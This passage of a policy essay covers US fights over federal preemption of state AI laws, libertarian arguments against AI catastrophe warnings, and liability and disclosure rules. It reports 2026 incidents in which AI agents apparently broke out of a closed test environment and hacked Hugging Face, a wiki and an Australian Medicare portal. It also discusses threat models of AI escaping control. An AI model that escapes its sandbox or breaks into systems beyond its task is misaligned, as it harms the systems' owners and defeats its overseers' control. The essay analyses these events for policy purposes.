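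States could no longer impose new duties on AI developers or create new grounds for suing them over what other people do with their models. This might change little for fraud, since the same law applies whether or not the fraud involved AI. It would matter more for the catastrophic harms that SB 1047 addressed. General law mostly acts after an injury, so few rules would apply beforehand unless Congress wrote some.

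### Attempts at federal preemption

Congress first tried a moratorium in the 2025 budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, according to the text quoted in the Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, noted that the clause had exceptions and that, under the Senate's version, states that kept regulating AI could lose federal money for AI infrastructure and rural broadband. Chilson and Smith had suggested similar funding conditions in March.

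The House passed the ten-year version in May 2025. A five-year compromise failed in the Senate, which voted 99–1 on July 1 to remove the clause, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who led the opposition, said the clause could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025).

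The Brennan Center's main objection was that Congress had no plan to replace the state rules with federal protections. Longe and Barkley, whose article appeared the day after the vote, replied that states could still use existing laws or pass technology-neutral ones. That is a fair answer for fraud or discrimination but a poor one for testing frontier models, because developers could have gone ten years without any legal requirement to test them.

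President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over these laws, restricted broadband grants to states with laws the administration objected to, and began work on a national framework, according to Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting 'cumbersome' state AI regulation* (2025). The order made exceptions for child safety, some data centre laws and states' own use of AI, as Tech Policy Press explained in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation*.

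No statement by the institute on this order has turned up, but Chilson and Smith asked for something very similar nine months earlier. The similarity does not show that they influenced the order. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, traces the order's commerce clause argument to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which made it in September 2025.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the institute still needed Congress to act. In the January 2026 letter, Chilson and his co-signatories, including Thierer, asked for temporary preemption while Congress wrote a national framework. They said this was "not about leaving AI unregulated", since existing laws and federal agencies would still govern it. Critics such as the Consumer Federation of America would have Congress write a national standard first and let that settle any conflicts between states.

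State lawmakers, including Wiener, often say they regulate AI because Congress has not. Chilson agrees that Congress should act. After the administration published its AI Action Plan, he and Koopman, the institute's chief executive, urged Congress to write laws supporting the plan in *Trump's AI Action Plan needs support from Congress*. Chilson and the state lawmakers disagree about who should make the rules in the meantime. A long moratorium on state laws gives Congress little reason to hurry, while a short one at least returns the power to the states if Congress does nothing.

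In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws in its four-page National Policy Framework for AI. Chilson praised the framework in his April article, comparing it to the term sheet that businesses exchange early in a negotiation. He argued that it did offer states something in return, because six of its seven sections covered other matters, such as protecting children and shielding electricity customers from the energy costs of data centres. He also cited a letter of support from more than thirty organisations, without mentioning that he had signed one for the institute.

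Some critics compared the framework to Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Chilson called the comparison "exactly backward". Section 230 limited liability under existing law, he wrote, whereas the framework would leave existing law alone and stop states from creating new kinds of liability. This is a reasonable defence of the framework, but it does not apply to the negative liability law he had requested in 2025, which would limit developers' liability for what third parties do, much as Section 230 does for websites.

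On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the next proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would preempt certain state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it includes a section on governing frontier AI, with provisions that refer to catastrophic risk, critical safety incidents and independent verification organisations, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

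One safety group said the plan still did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Two weeks after the plan's release, 203 legislators from 42 states urged Congress to reject its preemption clause. The clause would stop states from writing or enforcing laws on the development of any AI model, according to the Office of Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026).

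The draft combines temporary preemption with federal oversight of frontier developers. No statement by the institute on the draft has been found, so it is unclear how much federal regulation the institute would accept in exchange for preemption.

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a preemption law. EPIC, which has fought every federal preemption effort since the December 2025 order, maintains that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). November's elections have made the institute's preferred outcome harder to reach. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, Londono (2026) wrote for the libertarian Cato Institute that members of the new Congress want heavier regulation, though any bill would have to survive a veto by a president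 who prefers light regulation. He sees room for a modest compromise. Any national standard Congress agrees on may well be stricter than the one Chilson has been asking for.

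## How do Dourado and the institute answer warnings of catastrophe?

Dourado has said little about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and his clearest remarks on machine intelligence date from January 2023. Chilson answered the warnings directly in a 2026 book review. Dourado had left the institute by then, and nothing suggests that he contributed to the review.

### Dourado on machine intelligence

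During Dourado's question session on the Progress Forum, a reader of "Heretical thoughts on AI" suggested that if regulation kept AI out of most industries, the labs might concentrate on automating their own research. Better AI would then help them build better AI, and progress could speed up. Dourado's reply was about how to recognise intelligence in a machine and did not address this point.

He thought that tests designed for people can mislead when a computer takes them. Most people need several minutes to multiply two eight-digit numbers, and a calculator needs less than a second, but that doesn't make the calculator intelligent. He had once accepted Alan Turing's idea that a computer able to converse like a person would have human-level intelligence. ChatGPT persuaded him that conversation was easier for machines than people had thought. He wrote that ChatGPT had "no real cognition"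 and produced its answers from a statistical function.

Dourado thought it quite possible that an AI would score in the 98th percentile on a Mensa test by 2028 or earlier, though he would see this as mimicry of a few aspects of human intelligence. He expected parity with what he called "human brain experience" to take a couple of decades, because computers would have to become several orders of magnitude more efficient to match neurons. He admitted that this estimate could be far off because scientists may not understand how neurons work, and noted that a caterpillar more or less takes its brain apart to become a butterfly but still keeps some of its memories.

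The questioner found it hard to imagine a general language model reaching that Mensa score without doing a lot of cognitive work. To the questioner, denying that the work was "real" looked like a No True Scotsman argument, which protects a claim by redefining its terms, and it would keep Dourado from noticing how quickly the models were improving. The questioner was also willing to call calculators a transformative innovation, and language models were already much more general. The technology worked even though people understood it poorly, which worried the questioner because controlling it would probably take good theory.

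The questioner has had the stronger argument so far. Dourado's Mensa forecast was, if anything, too cautious, since by late 2026 AI systems were proving mathematical conjectures that specialists had failed to prove for decades. His brain forecast runs to the early 2040s and is hard to check, because no benchmark measures experience. He could also keep denying that machines have real cognition by calling each of their successes mimicry. But that denial would have little bearing on how dangerous they are, since a program can break into a computer without having experiences.

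### Dourado on collapse

In 2024 Dourado discussed a different kind of catastrophe, the collapse of civilisations. In an interview for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, he and Brink Lindsey talked about the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's theory that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for example by hiring administrators and raising taxes to pay them. In Tainter's view, each addition brings a smaller benefit than the last, until the society is vulnerable to a shock. Dourado was struck by Tainter's account of Romans who did not bother to fight the barbarians. He saw a similar apathy in America, thought that a lack of shared prosperity might be one cause, and proposed abundance as the remedy.

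Lindsey raised future pandemics and death cults that engineer viruses. Dourado replied that such a crisis might not overwhelm the country technologically, but that Americans had lost the cohesion to deal with one, so "we just won't respond". He spoke of AI only as a benefit, saying it could replace many doctors and reduce the paperwork of the rest if the rules allowed it.

The published summary of another 2024 interview, for Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Podcast*, mentions AI's potential but not its risks. No later statement by Dourado has turned up on existential risk, AI safety rules or alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. So it is unclear whether he has changed his mind since 2023.

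Dourado's remark about crises fits badly with permissionless innovation. Dealing with harms as they appear works only if somebody does it, and he doubts that Americans would in a serious crisis. He could answer that faster growth would restore their willingness to act, but that might take a generation.

### Chilson's review

Chilson gave his own answer in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems through training and so cannot fully specify the systems' goals. They argue that a superintelligent system whose goals differed even slightly from human values would pursue them relentlessly and eliminate anyone who interfered. They want governments to ban AI research and an international coalition to destroy rogue data centres, even at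 the risk of nuclear war. Chilson calls this "astoundingly casual authoritarianism".

He objects most to the book's definition of intelligence as predicting and steering the world. He says that including steering in the definition makes every intelligent system dangerous by assumption. But an economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam without clearing it. Steering also requires feedback, memory, lasting goals and some means of acting. In his view, language models only predict. Companies build agents from them, but he says the parts that set goals, plan and act rely on traditional techniques that engineers design and can interpret.

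The examples do show that prediction and steering can be separated. Chilson's argument also needs AI companies to keep them separate, and they mostly don't. The software around an agent may be ordinary code, but the model usually chooses the steps. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, described a test in which OpenAI told several models to complete a benchmark of hacking ability. The models carried out a plan that no engineer had designed and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the law firm Sparke Helmore, they first broke out of OpenAI's closed test environment.

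Chilson's other main argument is about complex systems. Markets also predict and steer, and they have made people richer even though nobody fully understands or controls them. A superintelligent AI would have to deal with markets, societies and ecosystems that react to whatever it does. Some of these are "computationally irreducible", meaning there is no shortcut for working out what they will do, so more computing power would not help much.

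This is a good argument against the idea that a superintelligence could plan the world's whole future. It is less reassuring about destruction, which takes much less foresight. For example, someone could release an engineered virus without being able to predict how the stock market would react.

Nielsen, a researcher at Astera, where Dourado now works, has warned against the reasoning in Chilson's review. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argued that many people find an AI escaping human control implausible and mistakenly dismiss existential risk altogether. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, along with the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. Dourado doesn't necessarily share this view. In the review, Chilson does accept that misuse, cybersecurity and economic disruption are real risks that need "thoughtful governance",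 but doesn't specify what that governance would be.

### Could danger come before disruption?

One reader of Dourado's essay explained how AI could cause a catastrophe even if his growth thesis is right and AI barely changes the economy. AI could become steadily more capable inside a laboratory while regulation kept it out of everyday life, and people would underestimate it until it escaped. On this view, Dourado's thesis makes economic disruption less likely to come before the danger, but does not make the danger itself less likely. Some readers may still find the thesis comforting, but Dourado did not use it in his forum answers to argue that catastrophe is unlikely.

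Suppose that AI becomes dangerous in year ten, however regulators treat housing and health care. In a lightly regulated economy, it might cause obvious upheaval in year seven, which would leave three years to prepare. If regulation delays the upheaval until year fifteen, it comes too late to warn anyone of the danger.

The argument assumes that regulation wouldn't change when the danger arrives, which is doubtful. AI companies need revenue or investors, and both would be scarcer if regulation closed most of the economy to their products, which could slow research. But the companies can earn money in lightly regulated fields such as software, and the questioner's feedback loop would speed research up. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

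Physical bottlenecks might also protect people to some extent. An AI that needed new factories or power stations to do harm would face the same delays as everyone else, at least while it depended on people who obey the law. But these delays wouldn't slow an AI that did harm by hacking, which doesn't require a permit.

The objection also assumes that economic upheaval is the main warning people would get. In 2026 they got a different warning when AI agents broke into computer systems while economists were still arguing about productivity. So slow growth is poor evidence of safety, but it does not mean that danger will come without warning. Whether people are warned depends on whether companies notice and report such incidents.

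### The 2026 incidents

OpenAI's record on this was poor. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. In the Hugging Face case, the hacking went on for days. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it.

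In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had also hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, dates the breach to June and reports that the agent opened both public and non-public files. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), the breach happened on July 18 and the portal held aggregate data on health spending. Albanese said he did not believe the agent had obtained personal information, but three other government systems may have been compromised, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*.

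Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* that officials were furious that OpenAI had taken months to tell them. But the government also had delays, according to emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Anthropic has also disclosed that its models entered real systems during tests, so the problem is not confined to OpenAI.

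A defender of permissionless innovation could reasonably call these failures trial and error. The known damage was modest, and a few small failures may teach companies to prevent a large one. But trial and error requires someone to notice the error, and the people affected by some of these failures could not learn from them for weeks or months.

Requiring a licence to release models would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in either, because it happened during an internal test and one of the models was an unreleased prototype. The break-in also poses a problem for Chilson and Smith's view that the law should regulate how people use AI and leave its development alone, since the harm came from the developer's own testing.

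### The limits of liability

Once the facts are known, these are fairly easy cases for a civil lawsuit. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which can afford to pay. Criminal liability is less certain, because hacking offences usually require a person to have intended the access. The limit on liability that Chilson and Smith proposed might not protect OpenAI, since it applies to damage that other people do with a developer's model.

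Liability is supposed to prevent harm as well as compensate for it, because a company that expects to pay will take care. For very large or hidden harms, however, the expected bill can be much smaller than the expected damage:

expected damage = p × H

expected bill = p × d × (H or W, whichever is smaller)

Here p is the probability of the accident, H the harm, d the chance that somebody traces the harm to the company and wins in court, and W everything the company owns. If a company worth $500 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. Even if the victims are certain to win, the company's expected bill is only $500 million, because it cannot pay more than it has. If they have only an even chance of tracing the harm to the company and winning, the expected bill falls to $250 million. The company then has little financial reason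 to spend more than that on prevention, although society would benefit if it spent much more.

Even when the harm would be irreversible, the threat of a lawsuit can make a company careful beforehand. But if the precautions fail, compensation cannot bring back the dead, and after a true catastrophe there might be no working court in which to sue.

The usual remedy for defendants who cannot pay is compulsory insurance, which most drivers must carry. An insurer with its own money at stake would inspect a developer's precautions and charge more if they were poor. But no insurer could cover $10 trillion, and if the law required insurance, a developer whom every insurer refused would be out of business, so developers would still need permission, from an insurance company instead of an official.

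### Disclosure, audits and the case for waiting

Requiring companies to report incidents would deal with the hidden part of the problem by raising d in the formula, while leaving them free to build and release what they like. Outside audits also fit within permissionless innovation if the auditor only publishes its findings, but an audit that a model must pass before release amounts to a licence.

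Dourado might not accept even the mild versions. In 2013 he and his Mercatus colleagues opposed making drone test sites adopt privacy policies, even though no official would have had to approve each flight. A duty to report actual breaches fits his views better because it applies only after a breach has occurred, though this is an inference. Chilson and Smith's proposed safe harbour could also include reporting if Congress added it to the list of practices that developers must follow.

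Sceptics of early regulation have a serious reply, which the policy analyst Dean Ball made in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Ball thinks lawmakers cannot govern AI well until they better understand its shape and economics. They may focus on AI escaping human control when the real problem is the concentration of power, or regulate models by computing power when they should regulate companies. They may also hand enforcement to bodies that AI interests have captured. Bad rules could also hinder solutions, such as open-source alternatives to the big companies' models. In cybersecurity, a rule against models that find software flaws would also take them away from the people who fix those flaws.

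Ball opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025 because he was impressed by new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure, including reports of serious safety incidents. Ball's case for waiting is much weaker against such rules, because incident reports would help lawmakers find out which danger they should regulate.
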